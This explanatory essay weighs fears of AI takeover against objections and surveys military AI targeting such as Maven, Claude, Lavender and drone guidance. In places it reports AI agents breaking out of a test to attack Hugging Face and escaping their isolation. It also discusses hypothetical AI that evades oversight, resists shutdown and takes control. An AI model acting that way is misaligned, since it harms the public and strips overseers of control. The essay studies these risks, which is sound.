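# Are fears of AI taking control of armed forces and society exaggerated? The case for taking them seriously, and the strongest objections

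## What is feared, and in what ways could the fear be exaggerated?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over people against their wishes, so that people can no longer overrule the systems or switch them off. Debate about it usually also covers the related fears that a small group could use obedient AI to seize power illegitimately, and that people could gradually lose influence as armies, firms and governments come to rely on machines. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, gave a similar warning less than ten years later, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked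 the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at its rival OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching how to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a thread on X he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. He was referring to a later generation of systems that would "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), not to today's chatbots.

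Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced the posts and urged readers to take them seriously, but conceded that outsiders could not verify or assess such vague warnings.

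Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". One of his concerns was an incident in July, when a swarm, or large group, of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as software or the internet, to carry out a task in many steps. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one command. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That window runs from March to September 2027, so this is one of the few warnings in the dispute that events can soon contradict. He asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and promised outside safety evaluators permanent, employee-level access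 to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised the same access, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

The essay's argument depends on misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a harmless example. Developers trained an agent to play a computer racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would teach it to win. Instead, it learned to drive in circles collecting points. This required neither malice nor consciousness, only a badly specified goal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes Amodei's claim that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. If he is right, the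 limited damage from the July attack is little comfort. But the argument assumes that misalignment stays roughly constant as capabilities grow, and executives at both companies have claimed that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time. They also accept that a more powerful model's lapses can have worse consequences, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Nobody in the exchange showed whether the improvement in alignment would outweigh the greater harm that lapses could cause.

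President Donald Trump gave the most dismissive reply. In a run of posts on Monday 14 September, reported in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance mostly attacked the proposed remedy instead of denying the danger. He told the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and said they should hand out defensive tools instead of asking for world governance of AI. Yet he also described Amodei as earnest and free of cynicism, according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*.

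On 15 September, Coxon admitted that specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone are very hard to convey, and said he had to work on explaining them. The Romanian outlet Digi24 reported this in *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, relaying The Guardian.

### What it means to be in control

Much of this dispute used the words "take over" and "control" without saying what they would consist of. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, made that complaint about the botnet Amodei described. She said the useful question is what taking over means operationally (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). We can make the term more precise by asking who decides, who can overrule the decision, and who can withdraw the power to decide.

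Suppose an army buys software to find targets. The program compares drone footage with intercepted phone signals and lists ten buildings a day as suspected command posts. An intelligence officer studies the footage of each building, strikes out three, and passes the rest to a commander, who chooses among them. If the program performs badly, the army removes it and the analysts go back to searching by hand. This army is using AI, but people still make the decisions, can overrule the program, and can remove it with little disruption.

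Two years later the program lists three hundred buildings a day, and the army has moved most of its analysts to other work. The officer still approves every target and may refuse any of them, but she has about a minute for each, and everything she knows about a building comes from the program that proposed it. She therefore has few grounds on which to disagree. If the army withdrew the program in the middle of a war, it would have hardly any targets. This army relies on AI but could still take the power back, though it would lose more by doing so with each month that passes.

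If AI were in control, the strikes would continue even after the army ordered the program to stop. The software might block the order, have hidden copies of itself elsewhere, or be able to stop anyone from carrying the order out. The answer to each of the three questions would then be the AI.

Autonomous weapons show why a single test of control is not enough. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, but a commander may still be able to recall it, and a government can later scrap the whole model line. Taking people out of the targeting decision removes one of three forms of human control and leaves the other two. This is a serious step, but still far from a takeover.

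The tests also need to specify who has control, because some people can keep it while others lose it. Suppose a general turns perfectly obedient AI weapons on his own parliament. He decides what they do, and he can overrule them or switch them off. Everyone else has lost control, even though the AI controls nobody.

### Three routes to losing it

News accounts tend to divide the danger in two. Veiga distinguishes a superintelligence that controls people from AI used by a rogue state or other malicious actors, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* makes much the same distinction. That division leaves out the possibility that people slowly lose influence without any AI rebelling or anyone acting maliciously.

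An AI takeover in the strict sense requires a misaligned system, the ability to act on its goal despite opposition, and access to things that matter in the physical world. Sceptics often dispute the first condition, arguing that AI models are tools with no purposes beyond those people give them. Brookings accepts that premise but still sees a danger, because a badly specified task is enough to create one. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent system to make paper clips. The system diverts resources from every other activity, recognises that people will want to stop it, and tries to survive so that it can make more paper clips, although nobody told it to protect itself. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio considers survival the most dangerous subgoal.

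Ability is the harder requirement to meet. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, found early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control. It also called the likelihood and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

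In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group takes power illegitimately using AI that obeys it. The group needs privileged access to capable systems and enough automation to replace the people on whom a coup normally depends, such as soldiers, police officers, censors and clerks. Those people can refuse to take part, as some have in the past, and replacing them with obedient software removes that check. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations writing in Arab News, warns that AI could concentrate economic and political influence in the hands of whoever controls the most capable systems. Amodei had raised the general problem in a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) previewed. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its social and political systems were ready.

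In gradual disempowerment, one institution after another turns to AI because it is faster or cheaper than people, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. People lose influence because part of it came from being needed. This can happen without a disobedient machine or a plot. Mekelberg fears a version of it. He writes that AI may prevent human mistakes but "could also bypass human judgment altogether", and that rival armed forces may let machines respond to each other in a crisis. There may be no particular day on which control is lost. A parliament keeps its legal right to withdraw the power it has delegated, but the consequences of using that right grow worse until no government is willing to accept them.

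One route can make another easier. An army that has already handed its logistics and targeting to software has given a misaligned system access it would otherwise have to steal. People plotting to seize power with AI that obeys only them have good reason to remove the logs and second approvals that might reveal misalignment. They could then find that the system does not obey them either. Fear of rogue AI might also help a few people seize power, if a government cited it to put every advanced system under their control. Remedies can conflict too. Training a military system to obey its commander without question makes it less likely to revolt, but also makes it easier for the commander to stage a coup.

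### Four ways to exaggerate

People can exaggerate the danger of AI taking control by overestimating how likely it is, expecting it too soon, assuming an unrealistic mechanism, or giving it too much attention compared with other harms. The critics of September 2026 did not all allege the same error.

Critics of Amodei's botnet scenario mainly questioned how it would work. Dhamani told Sabin that the internet runs across such different networks and technologies that a single takeover is nearly impossible, even for AI agents. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that an ordinary botnet runs almost free on the machines it hijacks, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company that sells access to its model can watch the traffic and cut it off. Attackers can avoid that check by running a freely available model, but they still have to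 pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In terms of the three tests, somebody can withdraw the power. Greg Notch, of the security firm Expel, thought the idea far-fetched and accused its proponents of skipping the steps between concept and reality.

Other specialists in the same article thought the damage plausible. Rahul Madduluri of the firm Doppel said that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The objections therefore cast serious doubt on the phrase "the entire internet", but much less on losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The limit Lee described would also weaken if agents learned to steal computing power at scale. Even if Amodei's forecast proved correct, though, controlling a large botnet would not give AI command of an army, and most of what an AI takeover requires would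 still not have happened.

Brookings argued in July 2025 that superintelligence would be extremely risky if misalignment remained unsolved, but that there was plenty of time, because progress had slowed and no evidence showed "glitchy AI agents" coming close to the research work of a human technician. It may well have been right about the risk, but its claim about time now looks weak. A year after Brookings wrote, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to isolate them, and in September 2026 the company announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

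The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, disagrees with Hubinger about how probable that outcome is. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs of their own. The first reason is weak, since the paper-clip case describes a highly capable system that does not value humanity. The second is better, provided those other AIs are aligned and controlled by enough different people. Franzen still sees a much higher risk in people sending AI on destructive missions against other people. Disputes over probability can also arise because the two sides mean different events. Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society,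 so somebody could think Hubinger's figure for extinction is ten times too high and still expect people to lose control.

A probability alone can't settle whether the subject gets too much attention. Mekelberg observes that a 10% chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella, but a 10% chance of human extinction is a reason to stop and think. He still wants societies to consider lost entry-level jobs and the resulting resentment before they turn to the most extreme scenarios. Brookings went further and advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, citing a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that compares such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. That advice relied on the danger being far off. Postponing work on a distant danger does little harm, but if the danger could arrive within a few years, postponement needs another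 justification, such as evidence that work done now would be useless or that present harms are grave enough to outweigh the danger.

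## What do armed forces already use AI for?

Armed forces use AI mainly to find and rank targets, and to keep drones on course when an enemy jams their radio links. Their staffs also use the same general-purpose models as civilian offices. The public record is fullest for the United States. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) runs Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve.

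### From sensor to strike

The most detailed public account of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. To see how the process works, suppose a drone films a missile launcher leaving a tunnel.

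Computer-vision software, which recognises kinds of objects in images, scans the footage and draws a yellow box around the launcher on an operator's screen. Without it, somebody would have to be watching that feed at that moment to spot the launcher, and the Pentagon has long had more cameras than people to watch their footage. The platform also takes in data from other sensors. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources by 2024.

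The box is only a guess, so an analyst has to identify the object. She can compare the video with radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, then accept or reject the label. Marine colonel Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting such material and 3% analysing it.

If she accepts the label, the launcher joins a list of possible targets. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can help decide where it belongs on the list. They search thousands of earlier detections for patterns, answer officers' questions in plain language and suggest courses of action. Another algorithm proposes weapons by ranking the aircraft and missiles within reach. The operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then picks one.

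Humans still approve strikes. Under US doctrine, as summarised in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), staff must positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike. But in an interview with the broadcaster NPR, reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, Manson said that Anthropic's Claude can help with everything short of the sign-off. By the time the commander sees the launcher, AI may have found it, helped to rank it, proposed the weapon and prepared much of the file. A busy commander may or may not examine that file closely. After approval, an operator sends the order from the same screen, a crew attacks, and drone video shows the staff the result.

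### Maven from 2017 to Claude

Project Maven began because the US military was collecting more video than it could watch. According to a recollection quoted in Breaking Defense (2024), teams of seven working every day of the week got through about 15% of the footage and threw the rest away. In 2017 one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project that April. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, recounts these events.

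Project Maven's first field trial, in Somalia at the end of 2017, went badly. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. The operators disconnected it. They tried again with help from a contractor, and during a live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of the detections were wrong. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the Somali experiments spared civilians, a benefit that supporters often claim for military AI. Civilian harm rose when Maven arrived, although that alone does not show that the software caused it.

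Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir then built the interface that became Maven Smart System, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps was using it to send Russian positions to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Maven had become a program of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which gives it a formal place in the budget, and that the agency was starting to examine what language models could add. Claude was added after Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks.

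*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports the best-known measure of what these additions achieved, which came from an anonymous NGA official. According to the official, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added to the platform. Processing a target means taking it through the necessary steps, so the figures don't measure how many targets were attacked or how many were correctly identified.

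The figures come from inside the programme. The most specific daily count in the public record, the 267 of 2022, is well below 1,000, but it covers only what one corps passed to a foreign army, so it does not refute the official. An assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 supports the general claim of a large gain. In those exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) also quotes the NGA's director as saying that targeting times fell substantially in exercises.

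### The war on Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a ceasefire on 8 April. It was the largest combat test Maven had faced. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI synthesised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and built strike packages (combinations of aircraft and weapons for an attack). CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry give a similar figure for target selection rather than strikes, writing that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets that day.

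The usual figure for the full 38 days is 13,000, but sources disagree about whether it counts strikes or targets. Kane and Chaudhry call it 13,000 strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, also spoke of strikes in a video of 9 April, which Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026) and JNS's *US commander* (2026) quoted. Yet CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, puts "13,000+" beside "Targets Struck". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also spoke of more than 13,000 targets in remarks that Newsmax's *Gen. Caine* (2026) reported. The official unit is therefore targets struck, and Cooper probably used "strikes" loosely. The difference matters because a single air base can be one target and take many strikes.

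CENTCOM's earlier fact sheets show that the pace of strikes fell during the campaign. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) reported about 6,000 targets struck, and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) reported more than 11,000. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the opening day, but averaged about 460 a day over the first 13 days, 310 over the next 16 and 220 over the last nine. If staff could process 5,000 targets a day, they could have processed 190,000 during the campaign, nearly 15 times the number US forces struck. Something other than processing speed must have limited the number of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth bombing.

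It is uncertain how much of the total AI accounts for. Caine said that more than 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning they appeared during the fighting. Fast detection and matching should have mattered most for these, since planners had presumably identified many of the other 9,000 beforehand. CENTCOM told Manson that AI tools had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds, but she told Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

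The larger claims about the first day are also doubtful. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion, which the United States managed without Maven and with a far larger staff. These figures are hard to reconcile, but they fit together better if AI mainly reduced the number of people needed to run a campaign of that size.

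### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI more often runs on the weapon itself. Both sides build millions of drones a year. Most are small craft that a pilot steers through a camera, and jamming can cut the radio link just before impact. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone flying towards it if the link fails. Steckler cites a CSIS report of March 2025 which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. Precision remained low, so drones that reached their targets did not necessarily destroy them. The technology is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, supplies guidance modules at $300 per drone.

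Later evidence shows wider use but does not include a comparable success rate. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article from the US Army War College, reports that Bumblebee drones, which steer themselves in the last phase of an attack, had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and have made thousands more since.

All of these systems still needed at least one pilot when Steckler wrote in August 2026, and many needed a crew. Someone has to find the target and judge whether it is what it appears to be. Computer vision handles familiar types of equipment reasonably well but has trouble telling a wrecked vehicle from a working one, or a soldier from a civilian. The best object-detection models that run on computers small enough for a cheap drone perform about 30% below their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene are far too slow for combat.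 Russian and Ukrainian troops also put out inflatable weapons and fake bunkers to fool each other's sensors.

Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. A growing number of Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which makes the link immune to radio jamming and keeps a person at the controls. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, are less mature than terminal guidance. They have their own vulnerabilities to jamming and still operate under at least one pilot. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, who would gain from enthusiasm about swarms, called the state of swarming "overstated".

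Terminal guidance does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still selects the target. Ruzic asserts that Russian target-selection algorithms run without meaningful human review. If confirmed, this would be strong evidence that autonomous weapons are in use, but it conflicts with Steckler's finding. It also fits poorly with a January 2026 strike that Ruzic himself describes, which began when reconnaissance drones sent back the target's coordinates. The regular use of fully autonomous attack drones in this war therefore remains unconfirmed. Kraus lists related machines that are still to come, an American drone that selects and fires at targets at sea and armed jet skis that operate on their own. Some defensive systems have been close to fully autonomous for decades. US Patriot air-defence batteries, for example, ran in a largely automatic mode in Iraq in 2003.

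### Office tools with 1.7 million users

Far more US defense personnel use AI for office work than for targeting. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, reports that the platform has 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the department's workforce. They had processed 11 million documents and built 100,000 custom AI agents with tools that require little or no programming. The essay's author, Joshua Marcuse, works for Google Public Sector, which helps supply the platform, so he has an interest in describing it as a success.

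These numbers show that the tools have spread, but not what they contribute. An active user may be an analyst who drafts every report with a model or a clerk who tries it now and then, and the number of agents people have built doesn't show how many they still use. Marcuse says staff report finishing tasks in minutes that once took days or weeks. The platform is also far removed from decisions to fire weapons. It is relevant to fears of AI taking control mainly because it puts agents into ordinary military work, where they could later take on larger jobs. Foreign Policy expects armed forces to adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

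### Russia, China and Israel

Public information about other countries is patchier, and much of it comes from parties with reasons to exaggerate. Russia's best-documented system is the Lancet, a loitering munition, or drone that circles an area before diving on a target. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7% of them hit, and some carried smuggled Nvidia modules for automatic targeting, according to Ruzic. The claimed hit rate is not very comparable to the Ukrainian figure of 70–80%, which measures how many drones reach their targets after a change in guidance.

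China has published its ambitions for military AI and held exercises, but it has no comparable record of using AI in combat. One of its goals for modernising its armed forces by 2035 is "intelligentization", which means adopting AI and related technology throughout them. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. In March 2026, unmanned boats practised patrol and interception together off Zhuhai, with AI distributing decisions among them. Ruzic takes this as a sign of deliberate institutional learning, though he concedes that he is inferring China's opaque internal processes from outward signs. An exercise against a cooperative opponent also shows little about how the boats would cope with jamming and deception.

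Israel has used AI targeting in war. Its Gospel system is broadly similar to Maven and combines satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to propose targets. The Belfer Center describes it as a means of high-precision targeting, but that is a claim about its purpose. Measuring its precision would require checking what was actually at the places it proposed.

### Did faster targeting change anything?

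Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that the increase in speed has neither brought strategic success in Iran nor changed how the United States fights. He compares the Iran figures with the military's counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which measured effort and were a poor guide to success. In his view, talk of AI-driven war overstates the change, because AI has sped up staff work while the aircraft, crews and missiles are much the same as before.

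Much of the evidence supports him. On the day of the ceasefire, *US forces will be 'hanging around' Middle East after Iran ceasefire* (Noury, 2026) described Iran as still defiant. JNS reported that Danny Citrinowicz, of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, judged that the campaign had not fundamentally changed Tehran's negotiating positions. His institute estimated that Iran still had about 2,500 missiles. The Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May, but *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta, 2026) reports that US operations concerning Iran continued without the operation's name.

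American commanders gave a more favourable account. Caine said the forces had met their objectives, destroyed about 80% of Iran's air-defence systems and sunk more than 90% of its regular fleet. Cooper called the outcome "a generational military defeat" for Iran. These are the attackers' own assessments. Even if they are accurate, Steckler can still be right, because a government can keep its policy after losing its navy.

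The objection is stronger against the idea that AI will win wars by itself than against the worry that armed forces are handing over control, because an organisation can come to depend on software that brings it no strategic success. The way the United States fights has also changed. If the exercises are a fair guide, a targeting cell now needs about one-hundredth of the staff it had in 2003. How much the Pentagon relies on Maven depends largely on whether it has kept enough trained people to do the work by hand, and the public cannot see whether it has.

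Other signs do point to reliance. Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). If the military no longer maintains those systems, it has less to fall back on. The reliance is uneven, though. Stanley said at a conference that the department was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains (Harper, 2026), so logistics still runs largely without a comparable system.

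A dispute in 2026 tested whether people could remove part of a military AI system. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and could not simply switch to other models, because fitting one into classified networks takes a great deal of work. On 1 May the department raised the number of suppliers it authorises for its most secret networks from one to eight. The government could order a model's removal, but it had to allow months for the change and line up other AI models as replacements. Removing Maven itself would mean going back to manual work or reviving the old systems, at a higher cost.

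No public account of Maven describes the software approving a strike by itself or continuing one against orders. On the three tests of control, people still make the decisions and can overrule the system or withdraw it, although withdrawing it has become harder and the quality of their decisions is disputed. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated".

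## When a person must approve a strike, does the person still decide?

An officer who approves a strike decides it only if she could discover that the recommendation was wrong and then refuse it. The main reason to doubt that she can is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by striking a bus that software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's correct advice, so an officer who refused every recommendation would not be a useful check either.

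To tell good recommendations from bad ones, the person approving a strike needs time to examine the target, and she needs information that did not come from the system she is checking. If she and the software rely on the same outdated map, she will confirm the software's mistake however long she looks. She also needs enough skill to recognise an error, and she must be free to refuse. That freedom is limited if her superiors count how many targets she approves, or if she is ordered to treat the software's answer as correct until somebody proves it wrong. Kahn and her co-authors point out that the commanders who wrote the procedure are at fault in such a case, and that training operators better would not fix the problem.

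More accurate software does not remove the problem. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a program get two hundred buildings right has little reason to study the next one closely, so she is less likely to catch the program's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

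### A thousand decisions an hour

According to Kane and Chaudhry, US intelligence officials have said publicly that they want staff to make 1,000 sound targeting decisions an hour with Maven's help. This is a goal rather than a measured rate, and many of the decisions could be rejections, but it allows a rough estimate of how much checking is possible. The number of reviewers needed at any one time is the number of decisions per hour times the minutes each one takes, divided by 60.

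Making 1,000 decisions an hour at ten minutes each takes 167 people working at once, or about 500 people a day in eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it takes only six people at once. The 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in the exercises described earlier. A team of that size could spend 72 seconds on each decision if they did nothing else.

Suppose the software has labelled a building as a command post. An analyst with ten minutes can replay the footage, compare it with a radar image or an intercepted call, look up when someone last confirmed what the building was, and check for a school or clinic next door. She can't watch the building for a day to see who goes in, or find out whether an informant lied. If she has 20 seconds, she can only check whether the picture roughly fits the label and the coordinates fall on the right roof. She has to rely on the file for the rest, and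 if it is wrong about who uses the building, she will almost certainly miss the error.

The risk of approving the software's labels without checking them depends on how often the software is wrong. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84% of the time. At those rates, Maven would get 400 of 1,000 labels wrong, and reviewers who approved everything would pass all 400 errors. If reviewers instead judged each object for themselves and were right 84% of the time, they would stop 336 of the errors and let 64 through, but they would also reject 96 correct labels. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that people and software make unrelated mistakes. A blurred image, for example, can mislead both.

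The 2024 figures are a poor guide to Maven today because they predate two years of development and concern the labelling of objects, which comes well before a decision to strike. But there is no newer public figure. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon, which has since cut its testing staff, has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed. They add that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

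The actual bombing was much slower than the goal. The roughly 1,000 targets on the opening day averaged 42 an hour, so seven people working at once could have spent ten minutes on each target. The military would have needed more people than that, since staff must also review the targets they reject, and legal reviews and estimates of civilian harm need specialists. But a force with tens of thousands of Maven users could have found enough reviewers. The pace of the strikes did not make careful review impossible, though the public does not know how much time reviewers took.

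### Patriot and Lavender

The Patriot air-defence system is the clearest case of failed supervision. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Operators were supervising the batteries, but had learned to trust the system's output while working in its largely automatic mode. Kane and Chaudhry recount that a Defense Science Board task force later found the operators had no way to question their sensor data when the system's assumptions stopped holding.

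In terms of the conditions above, the operators lacked independent information, and their training discouraged refusal. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation used the automatic settings by default. Automation bias was therefore one cause among several. The Patriot was a mature system with a narrow task and decades of testing, so the case gives no reason to expect newer, less predictable software to be easier to supervise.

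Lavender, an Israeli system, searched databases for people who might be militants. An investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry summarise, reported that Lavender had flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza, that officers put its error rate at 10%, and that human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If the error rate applied to the whole list, the system had wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. One person could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need about three years at ten minutes each. The list is not a count of people attacked, and the magazine's figures do not show how many of the 3,700 a reviewer removed.

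The Israeli military disputes parts of this account, and the claim that reviews took 20 seconds is contested. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting in a footnote, judge that the claim of reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

The alternative account is less comforting than it may seem, because people would exercise most of their judgment once, in advance, and much less of it over each person on the list. A commander who sets the confidence required for the whole list decides how many mistakes to tolerate, and a reviewer who looks at one name works within that choice. People would still control the system and could be held responsible for the results.

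### How people respond to a machine's advice

An experiment can show what an operator would have done without the machine, which real cases seldom do. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised on five pictures. In each of ten rounds, they then had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft. After they answered, a supposed teammate recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or switch. The researchers varied at random whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

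People with the least background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it, switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see the peak as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits. Switching measures how much people relied on AI, not how often they were wrong, because some of the advice was correct.

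A follow-up study came closer to measuring error. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. The AI's advice was correct in many of the trials, so these rates understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it. Using a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate that cadets would follow the AI 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, and civilians 18.2%.

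Both groups far more often made the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which cadets did in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They were far from approving advice automatically, though the researchers acknowledge that some may just have been sticking to their first answer.

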